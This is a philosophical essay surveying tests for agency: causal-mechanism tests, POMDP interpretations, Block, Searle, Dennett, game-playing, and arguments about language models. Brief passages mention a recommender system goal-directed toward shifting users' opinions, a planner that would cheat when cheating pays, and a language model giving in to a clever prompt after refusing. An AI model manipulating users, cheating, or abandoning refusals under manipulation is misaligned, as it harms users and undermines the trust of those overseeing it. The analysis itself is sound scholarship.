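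In a causal graph of this situation, one arrow runs from the mouse's decision to its position and another from its position to its payoff. Kenton and colleagues add a second layer of variables, called mechanisms, which determine how each of the original variables depends on its causes. The mechanism for position is how slippery the ice is, the mechanism for the payoff is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism for the decision is the mouse's decision rule. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holding the others fixed. If the decision rule changes when the cheese moves, the experimenter adds an arrow from the payoff's mechanism to the decision's.

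Many things respond to their surroundings without having any purpose, so the test also involves cutting the connection between the mouse's choice and where it ends up. A mouse that was choosing in order to get the cheese would then have no reason to respond to the cheese's location. If its rule still changed when the cheese moved, the response would have some other explanation.

Another test separates goals from means by removing a variable's effects. If position no longer affects whether the mouse gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice but still responds to changes in the payoff, so its position mattered only as a way to get the cheese. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow from one variable's mechanism to another's "terminal" if it remains when the first variable's effects are removed and disappears when the second variable's effects are removed. A variable is a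 decision if its mechanism receives a terminal arrow, and a payoff if its mechanism sends one.

### A card, a switch and a planner

The game with five counters shows how the cuts work. Suppose there are three machines that can each play first. One follows a card with the winning strategy for when whoever takes the last counter wins. Another stores strategies for both rules and has a switch that moves automatically when the rule changes. The third is a planner, which reads the rules and works back from the end of the game.

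When the rule changes so that whoever takes the last counter loses, the machine with the card still opens by taking two counters, so it is not an agent under the causal test. The other two machines now open by taking one instead of two.

Suppose that a coin toss decides who takes the last counter, whatever the players do, and that all the machines have this information. The machine with the switch still changes its opening when the rule changes. The planner calculates that its moves make no difference under either rule and, if it breaks ties in a fixed way, opens the same way under both. Only the planner passes, because only its response to the rule depended on what its moves would achieve. Watching ordinary games would never reveal this difference, because the two machines could make the same moves in all of them.

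A thermostat fails in the same way as the card. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built it differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that a thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is. They consider it an important insight that simple agents derive much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. On this view, the designers both assigned the thermostat's stakes and responded to them on its behalf.

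They apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy from rewards. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process counts as an agent. Once training ends and the policy is frozen, the policy generally does not. Orseau and colleagues, by contrast, consider AlphaGo's policy network a strong candidate for agency even though it only reacts. The network's moves are easiest to predict by assuming that it aims to win, but it would keep making the same moves if winning suddenly required something else. Treating it as an agent is therefore useful for predicting its next move, but misleading for predicting whether it will adapt to new rules.

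The word "agent" may also be too broad for what the causal test detects. A commenter on the forum post *Discovering Agents* suggested "consequentialist" instead. Someone who keeps promises regardless of the results would not change this policy if the results were different, so the test would not identify keeping a promise as a decision, even though it is a clear case of acting for a reason.

### What the causal test can miss

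Kenton and colleagues prove, under five assumptions, that their procedure recovers the correct game. One assumption is that every agent does what is best for it after every change to the game, which no real mouse would always do. In this respect the test is stricter than the grid world, where a triangle that took almost twice as many steps as necessary still counted as an agent.

They also give examples in which the procedure miscounts agents. If a robot helps a human and both have the same payoff, the procedure assigns all their decisions to one agent. If two agents can each directly affect only the other's payoff, it can overlook one of them. The procedure can therefore detect that an agent is present without correctly identifying which agents there are.

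The test can nevertheless find influences that are easy to miss in a design. Consider a system that recommends content and is rewarded for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than for actual clicks. Its designers might choose this reward in the hope of removing any incentive to change the user's opinions. Suppose they fitted the model to past users' clicks. If people had reacted differently to recommendations, the model would predict different clicks, and training would lead to a different policy. On this interpretation of the design, Kenton and colleagues conclude that the system's influence on users' opinions is goal-directed. The original diagram did not show this because it left out the fitting of the model to past clicks.

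### Beliefs and goals that fit a machine's states

Another approach is to look inside the machine. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) assume that the observer already knows how the machine's internal state changes, which they admit is a strong assumption. They then ask whether one can consistently interpret those states as beliefs and the outputs as rational actions.

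A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem with a hidden state. The state changes partly in response to the decision-maker's actions, and rewards depend on the state and the action. The decision-maker receives only sensor readings that depend on the state. The best strategy is to keep a probability for each possible state, update these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each reading, and choose the action with the highest expected total reward.

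An interpretation matches each internal state m of the machine with a belief ψ(m), which is a probability distribution over the hidden states. It has to meet two conditions. When an input moves the machine from m to m′, the new belief ψ(m′) must be what Bayes' rule gives for the old belief, the action and the input. And if ω(m) is the machine's output in state m, and π\* is the optimal policy for the problem, then

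ω(m) = π\*(ψ(m)).

Biehl and Virgo illustrate this with a problem that E. J. Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability that the hidden state is 1 rather than 2. The machine outputs action 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. Suppose the number is 0, so the machine "believes" that the hidden state is certainly 2, and it outputs action 1. According to the model, the hidden state then becomes 1 or 2 with equal probability. The next input is 1 with a probability of 1/5 if the new hidden state is 1, and 3/5 if it is 2. If the input is in fact 1, Bayes' rule gives

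(1/2 × 1/5) / (1/2 × 1/5 + 1/2 × 3/5) = 1/4.

The machine updates its number m by a fixed formula, without applying Bayes' rule. When m is at most 0.1188 and the input is 1, the new number is 15/(6m + 20) − 1/2. At m = 0 this gives 1/4, the same result as Bayes' rule. The formula also matches Bayes' rule for the other states and inputs, so the interpretation is consistent. Since 1/4 is above 0.1188, the machine outputs action 2 next.

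This test checks for consistency, so a machine can pass it even if its beliefs are false. If the world is quite unlike the machine's model, its actions may be useless, but one can still interpret it as reasoning correctly from its premises. Biehl and Virgo use the word "agent" for the machine and the interpretation together, rather than for the machine alone.

The machine also never receives the rewards, which exist only in the interpretation, so this test cannot show whether the stakes belong to the machine or someone has assigned them. The test would exclude most living things, because it requires beliefs to follow Bayes' rule exactly and an animal that merely approximated the rule would fail. The machine with the card passes, since we can easily interpret it as keeping track of the counters and trying to take the last one. Unlike Kenton and colleagues, Biehl and Virgo don't require the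 machine to adapt when the rules change.

### Degrees of functional agency

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* defines "functional agency" by three conditions: a system generates actions, has a model of their outcomes, and adapts to maintain or improve its performance when its actions begin to have different effects. Each condition comes in degrees, and the paper compares five examples.

| System | Basis for its actions | Model of outcomes | Adaptation |
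|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Current temperature | None; the design takes its place | None |
| Driverless car | Estimated state of the car and its surroundings | Effects of steering and braking | Adjusts to conditions |
| Robotic gripper | Estimated position of the object | Effects of its grip and motion | Updates its policy after success or failure |
| Language model | Context of the session | Correlations between prompts and responses | Adjusts to the context |
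| Human | Flexible knowledge and beliefs | Imagined alternatives to what happened | Evaluates and changes how it learns |

The thermostat generates actions but lacks the other two parts, so it doesn't have functional agency. The other entries are the paper's judgements, not measurements. The entry for language models dates from 2025 and describes a model answering prompts. The numbers inside a language model stay the same during a conversation, but its responses can change with what someone tells it. If it learned from a prompt that the last taker now loses, and changed its opening move for that reason, it would adapt without retraining. So a frozen network may not have a frozen policy in the sense that matters to Kenton and colleagues.

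Functional agency requires autonomy only in means. The system has to find its own way to a goal, but someone else can set the goal, so assigned stakes are enough. The paper contrasts autonomy in means with autonomy in ends, a stronger condition that would require a system to generate its own goals.

### The triviality objection

The question of whether a definition like this excludes anything is older than most of the tests. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, a founding text of cybernetics, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) called an object's behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a goal. They defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with some other object or event. They also required the behaviour to be active, meaning that the object itself supplies the energy.

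They didn't think all machines qualified. A roulette wheel is designed to have no purpose. A clock has a purpose for its owner, but its movement isn't directed at any final condition. A torpedo that seeks its target does qualify. They conceded that the phrase "may be interpreted" was vague, and even that the definition was "operationally largely meaningless", but they thought the concept too useful to give up.

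Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected that the terms Rosenblueth and colleagues used to define purposeful behaviour fit almost anything. They had defined behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings, and Taylor pointed out that a still object would then be behaving whenever other things moved around it. He also took "correlation" in its ordinary sense of some mutual relationship, which makes a final condition correlated with something easy to find. A wound clock, for example, supplies its own energy, and when it runs down its hands come to rest at a definite place on the dial. One can exclude the clock by saying that it wasn't trying to stop there, but the definition was supposed to explain trying. Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, replied with some exasperation that Taylor objected to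 almost everything in their paper.

Their 1943 paper does contain a better answer in its account of negative feedback, in which a system's distance from its goal controls what it does. The torpedo turns if its target moves, but the clock's hands stop in the same place even if someone moves the numbers on the dial. This is an early form of the idea that one finds a system's goal by interfering with it. However, it is a weaker test than the one Kenton and colleagues proposed in 2022. A thermostat would pass the 1943 test because it corrects its errors by negative feedback, but it fails the 2022 test because it can't adapt to a reversed heater.

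The objection applies to newer definitions too. Every deterministic machine, including a thermostat or a clock, has at least one consistent interpretation of the kind that Biehl and Virgo define. In this interpretation, the hidden state of a POMDP is a copy of the machine's own state and changes as the machine's does, whatever action it takes. The reward is 1 for the output that the machine in fact gives in each state and 0 for any other. Each internal state then corresponds to a certain and correct belief, the beliefs update as Bayes' rule requires, and every output is optimal. This interpretation is useless because it merely repeats what the machine does. To exclude it, a definition must restrict which problems count as well as require consistency.

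### Many goals for the same behaviour

A related difficulty arises even when a system clearly has some goal. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a system's rewards from its behaviour. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) cites a classical result from that field that a reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with any behaviour, because no action is then a mistake. Under that reward, the planner and a machine that always takes one counter both play perfectly.

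The grid-world test can deal with this because it scores a goal by how accurately it predicts the moves, not just by whether it is consistent with them. An agent with a goal of zero would find all four moves equally good and pick at random, so each move would have a probability of 1/4. The zero goal is therefore consistent with the ten moves toward the red balloon but gives them a probability of about one in a million, whereas the goal of reaching the red balloon gives them 1/11.

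Goals are harder to rule out when the system may be irrational. Suppose that in a game where whoever takes the last counter wins, the first player faces five counters and takes one. Perhaps this player wants to win and plays badly, or wants to lose and plays well. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. An explanation has to combine a goal with an account of how the system pursues it, and some of the simplest combinations are absurd. For example, the player could be perfectly rational, with the sole goal of making exactly the moves it makes. Any explanation can also be reversed with almost no added length, so that a player who skilfully seeks something becomes one who tries to avoid it and does so as badly as possible.

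Orseau and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing only four goals and a narrow range of ways to pursue them. These limits are sensible for a triangle among balloons, but the observer has to supply them. Experiments provide more information. If a rule change reverses the stakes, so that whoever takes the last counter loses, a player that wanted to win should change its opening move, but one whose goal was simply to take one counter will not. The experimenter still has to assume that the system knows about the change and isn't just making another mistake.

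### Agency relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues generalize from such problems, arguing that one can only measure agency relative to a frame. They adapt four conditions for agency from Barandiaran and colleagues and argue that each depends on the frame.

An agent needs a boundary, and there can be more than one place to draw it. If a person feels the way with a stick, the agent could include the stick or leave it out. If a child plays the game with the counters from a card, the player could be the child alone or the child and the card together. For a learning system built on a neural network, the boundary could enclose the whole network or only its last few layers, and the choice affects which policy is optimal.

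An agent must also be the source of its actions. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it does something, but the energy came from elsewhere. A bird flapping its wings is a more convincing source. To make the distinction precise, Abel and colleagues use the causal test, but note that its result depends on which variables one includes. Kenton and colleagues make the same point. In the mouse example, if the graph leaves out the cheese, the procedure identifies position as the payoff, and the mouse seems to value the right-hand square for its own sake.

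The third condition is having a goal. Someone could describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° as having the goal of doing so, or a rock as trying to convince everyone that it is a rock. Excluding such goals as meaningless requires a principle, and Abel and colleagues regard the choice of principle as part of the frame.

The last condition is that the system adapts to its inputs. A fixed policy takes different actions in different situations, which is a kind of adaptation, but it always takes the same action in the same situation, which is a reason to call it unchanging. Whether it meets the condition depends on which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

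Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, and leave a formal proof and a mathematical definition of a frame for later work. They show persuasively that several choices come before any verdict on agency, but they also call those choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim. In physics, speed depends on a frame of reference, but physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another and agree on the result. Without similar rules for frames of agency, it is unclear how much two observers with different frames really disagree.

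Kenton expects that merging variables into coarser ones would not usually change whether a system contains any agents, though he has no results to support this. Merging can change the number of agents. In one kind of learning system, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts their rewards. A detailed graph of this system contains two agents with different payoffs, but a coarser graph contains just one. Kenton and colleagues accept both graphs as accurate.

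### How to choose a frame

The tests suggest several reasons to prefer one frame over another, including simplicity. Describing a system as an agent is useful when its goal can be stated much more briefly than the behaviour it explains. "Reach the red balloon" meets this standard, unlike "make exactly these ten moves". But as the more ambitious version of the grid-world test showed, what counts as brief depends on the language of the description and on whether the measure also counts the planning needed to turn the goal into behaviour.

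Experiments give a firmer reason, because they can show that a claim about what a system would do under changed conditions is false. Once two observers agree on the variables, they can change the payoff and see whether the system responds, and neither can decide the answer by choosing a description. They still have to choose the variables, but that choice isn't entirely free. Kenton and colleagues advise that it should be clear how each variable could be measured and changed. A rock's supposed goal of convincing people that it is a rock does badly by this standard, since changing people's beliefs wouldn't affect the rock.

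A third possibility is Dennett's criterion of usefulness, which Abel and colleagues suggest researchers might formalise as a rule for choosing frames by how well they predict or explain. The answer could then vary with the purpose. Attributing desires to a thermostat doesn't help an engineer repair it, whereas someone playing Go against a neural network can make little use of a list of its weights. Dennett still holds that how well each description predicts is a matter of fact.

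The game-theoretic definition needs a restriction of this kind because its most permissive form requires only that there be some game in which the system qualifies. A stone rolling down a rough slope can go left or right at each bump, the laws of physics determine which way it goes in every situation, and someone can assign it a payoff of 1 for reaching a particular ditch, so it meets all three conditions. Naming the game in advance doesn't exclude the stone, since someone could choose the ditch before releasing it. The stricter reading excludes it by requiring the strategy to respond to the stakes, because the stone would roll the same way if the payoff moved to a different ditch.

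## Thought experiments: whether a good strategy is enough

The stricter reading of the game-theoretic definition excludes the rolling stone but still counts the planner as an agent. Several philosophers think even this reading is too broad. They describe systems that talk or play perfectly well and ask whether anything in them is really talking or playing.

### A table of answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines programmers who write down every sensible conversation that would fit into an hour. When someone types a remark, their machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the second line. After the next remark it looks for conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on until the hour is up. Block's argument is roughly this:

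1. The machine can answer sensibly whatever anyone types.
2. It has no intelligence, because the programmers did all the thinking when they wrote the table.
3. So the capacity to answer sensibly is not enough for intelligence, which also depends on how a system arrives at its answers.

The usual reply is that nobody could build the table. If a person had 1,000 sensible remarks to choose from each time, twenty remarks would require 10⁶⁰ conversations, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. A real machine would have to work out its answers from something smaller, so good conversation is still strong evidence of real processing. Block accepts that the table is impossible in practice, but he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence *is*, and a conceivable counterexample is enough to refute such a claim.

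The table for the game with five counters has only five lines, so the coin-toss test can distinguish a machine that uses it from the planner. A machine with a bigger table would pass that test if the table included a line for the coin toss, and it could include lines for any other rule that someone might announce. For any limited set of games, a table can list the planner's moves in all of them. If the two machines still differ, they differ in how they produce their moves.

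Block's second premise is less convincing when the subject is agency. A child who reads the moves from a card is playing the game, and a grandmaster is already acting while playing the first fifteen moves of an opening from memory. How a player produces its moves matters most in situations the table doesn't cover. Someone who knows to leave a multiple of three can handle any number of counters, whereas the five-line table has no entry for six. The game-theoretic definition only requires a rule for the situations that can arise in a given game, so a machine with the table can be a player in that game, though perhaps in no other.

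### The Chinese room

John Searle's argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) applies to any system that runs a program, whether or not it uses a table. A man who reads only English sits in a room with a rule book. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the book to match the characters by shape and choose which ones to pass back. His answers are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, but he doesn't understand any Chinese. In 1999, Searle added a version in which the symbols describe positions on a chessboard. The man wins games by following the book, without knowing what chess is.

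1. A program handles symbols purely by their form.
2. Understanding requires a grasp of what symbols mean.
3. The man has everything that running the program could give him, and he grasps no meanings.
4. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

Many critics answer that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole room understands. Searle replied that the man could memorise the book and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not know any Chinese. The critics can respond that his brain would be running two systems, and that questioning him in English tests only one of them. Experiments are unlikely to settle this, because both sides agree about everything the man and the book do.

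The chess room is easier to classify under the game-theoretic definition. The room as a whole holds White's position and makes White's moves. The man holds a position in a different game, in which he follows the book and perhaps earns a wage. Neither has to understand chess to be a player, so the room can still be one even if Searle's argument is right. His argument counts against the stronger claim that the room's moves are intentional actions on the standard view, which would require a desire to win and beliefs about the board.

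### Derived goals

Searle also distinguishes meaning that something has in itself from meaning that it derives from someone else. The word "milk" on a shopping list means milk because the person who wrote it meant milk. Applied to a machine's goals, the argument is:

1. A chess program's states are about checkmate only because people designed and use them that way.
2. A goal that exists only through other people's purposes belongs to those people.
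3. So the program has no goal of its own.

Dennett replies in *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987) with the example of a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. Its owners move it to Panama, where a local coin, the quarter-balboa, sets off the same mechanism. Accepting that coin would have been a mistake in America but is correct in Panama, although nothing inside the machine has changed.

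Dennett then imagines someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and will be frozen in a capsule until then. To protect the capsule, this person builds a robot that can find energy, avoid danger, deal with other robots and make its own plans. All the robot's goals derive from the sleeper's wish to survive. But if organisms evolved as vehicles for the survival of their genes, human goals are derived in much the same way. So if derived goals can't be real goals, humans have no real goals.

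One objection is that natural selection doesn't want anything, so it has no purposes to pass on. Human goals would then have a cause, but nobody would have intended them. Dennett agrees that natural selection has no mind, but he denies that this gives human states a meaning independent of all interpretation. One can reject that conclusion and still accept his point about origins. People don't choose to find burns painful, but the pain is still their own even though it has an evolutionary history.

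The second premise is more plausible if it is about whether a goal still depends on other people, and not just where the goal came from. If everyone forgot about chess, a chess program would keep computing the same numbers, but nothing would connect them to chess rather than to some other game with the same structure. The robot depends less on anyone's interpretation, because it would still have to find energy while its owner slept.

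### Giving a damn

The philosopher John Haugeland made a blunter complaint in *Understanding Natural Language* (1979), where he wrote that "computers don't give a damn". People understand stories partly because they care about the kinds of things that happen in them, such as losing a friend. In *Truth and Rule-Following* (1998), he developed a related idea using chess, which one can set out as follows:

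1. To play chess is to hold oneself and one's opponent to the rules, and to care how the game turns out.
2. A chess program does neither.
3. So a chess program produces moves but does not play chess.

Suppose a rook turns up on a square it could not have reached legally. A chess player cannot just carry on. She might check the game record, accuse her opponent, put the rook back or abandon the game. A toddler who copies how adults push the pieces around would carry on happily.

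Whether the second premise is true depends on what caring adds to responding to payoffs. The planner responds to payoffs. If it could hide a counter, and its only payoff were 1 for taking the last counter, it would cheat whenever cheating helped. Its designers could stop this by giving a payoff of 0 for any game in which it hides a counter. Nguyen (2019) takes a similar idea from the philosopher Bernard Suits in *Games and the Art of Agency*. A marathon runner doesn't take a taxi to the finish, because the goal is to get there by the permitted means.

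Payoffs can therefore represent a refusal to cheat, but someone who holds herself to the rules also watches for breaches, including her own, and corrects them. A machine could do this too, and most chess programs already reject an opponent's illegal move. Haugeland could answer that a program does this only because its designers hold it to the rules, but this repeats the argument about derived goals.

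Caring about winning is harder to reduce to payoffs. A payoff ranks outcomes and so guides the choice of moves. Someone who cares about the outcome also practises beforehand, gives up other things to win, and is disappointed by a defeat. A program that learns from its results partly resembles such a player, since a loss changes how it plays later. Caring in Haugeland's sense therefore requires more than responding to payoffs. The player itself must also uphold the rules under which the payoffs count, and the outcome must matter to it in some way beyond its choice of moves. Survival may be what makes outcomes matter to living things. But in many games, human players don't seem to care about winning once the game is over.

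### Players with borrowed goals

Nguyen calls these people striving players. A striving player takes on the goal of winning in order to have the struggle, whereas an achievement player wants to win for its own sake or for what winning brings. Nguyen played racquetball with his wife for health and enjoyment, and tried hard to beat her in each game. If a professional had offered free lessons to him alone, he could reasonably have refused, because they would have made the games one-sided. Someone who wanted to win as many games as possible would have accepted.

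Some games only make sense if people can play like this. In one party game, everyone puts a paper bag on their head and stumbles around trying to pull off the others' bags. The last person still wearing a bag wins, and the best part is watching how long they take to notice. The game is only fun if people try to win, but nobody plays it for the sake of winning.

In these games, the rules assign the stakes. In a board game, for example, the player with the most green tokens might win. The players don't care about green tokens before the game, may care intensely during it, and stop caring when it ends. Nguyen calls such goals disposable ends. He argues that players have to treat winning almost as a final end while the game lasts. Otherwise, a chess player who enjoys the struggle would have reason to avoid checkmate and prolong the game. He describes a ten-year-old who did something similar in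 Monopoly. Whenever his father was about to go bankrupt, the boy gave him money so that he could bankrupt him again.

Striving players may only pretend to want to win. Camp (2023) sets out the case for this view in *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in “Games”*. On this view, a cinemagoer's racing heart isn't real fear if he stays in his seat, and a player's excitement isn't a real desire to win if the player does nothing outside the game to support that desire. The same standard makes it hard to say that a chess program cares.

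Nguyen replies by comparing games with make-believe. Children who pretend that tree stumps are bears run toward more stumps because their real goal is to enjoy being frightened, so the pretend goal of escaping does not guide what they do. In a game, the goal of winning guides the player's moves, determines what the player should have done, and makes success and failure gripping.

Camp doubts that this settles the matter, since both sides agree about how players behave and what they experience. She agrees with Nguyen that the goal is real, but thinks players seldom shut out the rest of their lives. In her experience, even absorbed players keep track of how the others feel, which affects their moves.

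If striving players really do play, then a player doesn't have to keep caring about winning after the game ends. Nguyen thinks a goal does three things for a player. It guides their moves, sets a standard for judging those moves, and lets them experience success and failure. A chess program's moves are guided by its payoff. Its goal arguably sets a standard too, since a move that throws away a won position is a blunder given that goal. The clearest difference is the experience of success and failure, which raises the separate question of consciousness.

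### The salesman's pill

Another argument would rule out both striving play and goals that designers install in machines. Nguyen takes it from a 1997 book by the philosopher Elijah Millgram. In Millgram's example, a car salesman would sell more if he were enthusiastic about moonroofs, so he takes a pill that makes him want one. He later loses his job and is offered a car with a discount on the extras. Millgram thinks the salesman would not pay for a moonroof, because he would remember why he took the pill.

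1. A real desire commits a person to acting on it.
2. If the only reason for having a desire is that having it is useful, that gives no reason to pursue what it is a desire for.
3. So a desire acquired purely for its usefulness is not a real desire.

Nguyen accepts this for the salesman but thinks the second premise is too general. The salesman benefits from just having the desire, since it makes him sound enthusiastic, but the striving player benefits only by acting on the desire to win, because there is no struggle unless the player tries to win. The player's reason for acquiring the desire is therefore also a reason to act on it.

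People who build a chess program also want it to pursue the goal they give it, so their reason has the same form as the player's. But in striving play, the person who has the reason for adopting the goal also pursues it, whereas here the designers have the reason and the program pursues the goal. This is a more precise version of the complaint that a machine's goals are only derived.

### Choosing the game

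Nguyen describes striving play as one agency nested inside another. While someone plays, the goal of winning governs their moves, but their wider interests still govern whether they play at all. Players stop when a fire alarm goes off, or when they realise that charades is making everyone at the party miserable. Winning then stops seeming worthwhile, rather than being outweighed by something more important. *Games Unlike Life* (Nguyen, 2023) adds that players may switch back and forth between the two points of view, looking up from their calculations now and then to see whether their friends are enjoying themselves.

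A chess program has no such wider interests, so the difference might lie in the player's prior choice to play. *Coverage Shortfalls at the Library of Agency* (Millgram, 2023) describes what games leave out. Chess players can't propose halfway through a game that weakening the king's armies should be enough. The goal and the rules also limit what counts as a reason. A threat to the queen is a reason not to move a rook, but the fact that castles are relics of feudalism is not. Outside games, almost anything can turn out to be relevant. Millgram, for example, was writing in quarantine, on a trip he would not have taken had he known that an epidemic would confine him. People can also discover that something outside their goals matters, and change their ultimate goals as a result.

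Millgram presents this as a reminder about the limits of games rather than an objection to Nguyen. It is a more serious problem for the game-theoretic definition, which requires defined stakes. Someone working out what to care about has no fixed payoffs to respond to, yet is as clearly an agent as anyone. Describing this as a larger game whose payoffs the person hasn't discovered yet doesn't solve the problem, because those payoffs wouldn't explain what the person does.

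Nguyen answers that people do reflect on their goals when they choose among games. They try one out, ask whether the struggle was worth having, and then play it again or give it up. They can also compare how different goals change the play. In the board game Tigris & Euphrates, for example, players score only for the kind of goods they have least of, so they protect their own weaknesses and exploit those of others. But Nguyen accepts that someone forced to play a single game would get no practice in this reflection. Millgram had already granted that choosing among games provides such practice, though he doubts that many people use games this way, just as most library visitors go straight to the book they came for.

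Someone can be a player without choosing to play. A pupil whose teacher makes her play dodgeball is still acting when she dodges the ball. Unlike an ordinary chess program, she can also judge the game by something outside it. She can stop trying, notice that a friend is hurt, or decide that the game is stupid.

Designers could give a machine some of this ability by adding a second program that watches the first, stops the game when an alarm sounds, and picks the next game according to some other payoff. The designers would assign that payoff too, but people's deepest concerns may not be so different. Millgram argues that nobody could have arrived at all of these concerns by reasoning, since reasoning depends on already caring about some things. He suggests that people may adopt their life goals much as they adopt the goals of games, and then forget that they did.

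The difference is therefore more likely to lie in whether a system can revise its goals, including its outermost ones, when it discovers that something else matters. Systems can have this ability to different degrees, and nothing in Nguyen's account shows that a machine could never have it. He relies on a traditional idea of agency as acting for a reason, declines to define agency in general, and allows that he may be describing only human agency.

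### Optimisation and norms

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that one large class of machines can never be agents. The argument concerns language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those rankings by giving each answer a single score, and training adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher. Sarma uses "norm" to mean a standard, such as "do not assert what you lack the evidence for", that applies even in situations nobody foresaw.

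1. An agent must treat some limits as absolute, and must have a mechanism outside its pursuit of any goal that stops it when it is about to cross one.
2. A system whose every step maximises a single score cannot do either, because it weighs everything against everything else and always takes the best option available.
3. Language models trained in this way are such systems.
4. So they are not agents, and no increase in scale will make them agents.

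Sarma illustrates the second premise by supposing that accuracy adds 100 to a system's score. The system will then sacrifice accuracy whenever pleasing the user instead adds 101. For the first premise, Sarma compares a pilot with an autopilot in a storm. When the instruments contradict each other, the autopilot keeps calculating, whereas the pilot stops relying on them. Sarma argues that the alarm that stops the pilot cannot be just another calculation, because a faulty system can't reliably work out that it is faulty.

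The third premise is the weakest. Training maximises a score, but a finished model doesn't normally use that score when it generates text. It computes probabilities for the next piece of text, and a procedure uses them to select that piece. Sarma considers the objection that humans are also products of optimisation, and replies that natural selection gave people mechanisms that work by their own logic instead of calculating fitness at every moment. The same could be true of a trained network, so being shaped by optimisation doesn't make a language model an optimiser any more than it makes a person one.

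Sarma also dismisses safety filters that block certain outputs, because they control the system from outside. Whether a filter is outside the system depends on where the system's boundary is drawn, which is one of the choices in a frame. Sarma credits people with mechanisms in the front of the brain that override reward signals from deeper regions. Someone who drew the boundary around only those deeper regions would call these mechanisms external control too.

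The argument would exclude many people if applied strictly. Sarma writes that a system that gives up a limit under enough pressure never had a limit, only a strong preference. Most people would break almost any rule if the threat or the reward were large enough, and a strict utilitarian would do so on principle. Sarma answers that people keep the capacity to stop even when they fail to use it. But a language model that refuses a request and then gives in to a clever prompt might also have the capacity and have failed to use it. Sarma holds that an observer can establish from outside that a system lacks the capacity, but not that it has it, so an observer could not confirm it in a human either.

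Sarma is also inconsistent about whether people can lose this capacity. Sarma writes in one passage that professionals who check AI outputs under time pressure may end up unable to stop at all, but in another that humans can always recognise and reverse the damage. If the first claim is right, an overworked doctor could, by Sarma's definition, cease to be an agent while still examining patients, signing forms and deciding when to go home.

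### Standing within a practice

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, reaches a similar conclusion about language models without relying on how they work. Fenoglio draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that following a rule takes more than producing the right results. A machine does not follow the rule of addition just because its outputs match the sums in an arithmetic book. It would also have to belong to a practice in which others can correct its answers and ask for reasons. Fenoglio combines this with Robert Brandom's account of conversation, in which speakers keep track of what each has committed to and is entitled to claim.

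1. To make a commitment is to hold a position in a practice whose members assess one another, can penalise one another, and lose entitlements when they fail.
2. People assess what a language model produces, but the model does not assess anyone in this sense, and it does not bear the consequences.
3. So the model makes no commitments, however capable it is.

In this view, a practice confers normative standing on its members, and no amount of good behaviour can prove that a system has it. The game-theoretic definition works a little like this, because holding White's position in chess depends on the game and not on anything inside the player. But unlike White's position, which only gives its holder moves to make, Fenoglio's also exposes its holder to loss, so standing comes with something close to own stakes.

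This doesn't exclude machines as such, and Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system a position of this kind. But it's unclear how any practice could have started. If standing comes only from those who already have it, then the first humans who corrected one another had none to give. A defender can reply that they conferred it on one another at the same time, but then groups of machines might do the same. Fenoglio considers a study in which conventions emerged among interacting language models and denies that these are norms until people treat them as such. Without a further reason why human recognition counts and machine recognition doesn't, this denial looks like a decision to favour humans.

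The argument also excludes some humans. It implies that a newborn baby makes no commitments, which is perhaps right, since nobody thinks babies make assertions. Adults who are shut out of a practice are a harder case. In the slave states of America, courts generally refused to hear enslaved people testify against white people. Fenoglio could reply that enslaved people held one another to account and so had standing in practices of their own. But if someone had been cut off from those practices too, the courts would still have been wrong to treat that person as unable to testify. They would have failed to recognise a fact about the person that no practice had created.

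## Living things: stakes that come from a system's own survival

Animals competed for food and mates long before anyone played games. Biologists often describe this competition with game theory, and their success supports the game-theoretic definition of an agent, since most of the animals don't know they are playing a game. But living things also inspire the main objection to the definition, because an animal that keeps failing dies, while a chess program keeps running however often it loses.

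### Inherited strategies

In an evolutionary game, the players inherit their strategies and the payoffs are offspring. Richard Lewontin was the first to apply game theory explicitly to evolution, in 1961, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price made the approach widely known in 1973 with a paper on why animals fight.

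Their best-known game has two strategies, hawk and dove, both found within one species. When two animals want the same resource, a hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt. A dove makes threatening displays but retreats if the other animal attacks. The resource has a fixed value, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as an increase in the winner's Darwinian fitness. Suppose the resource means two extra offspring and an injury means four fewer. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning or getting hurt, so each gets (2 − 4)/2 = −1 on average. When two doves meet, each gets the resource half the time, for an average of 1.

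| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk's payoff | −1 | 2 |
| Dove's payoff | 0 | 1 |

If a fraction p of the animals are hawks and they meet at random, the average payoffs are

hawk: −p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 3p

dove: 1 − p.

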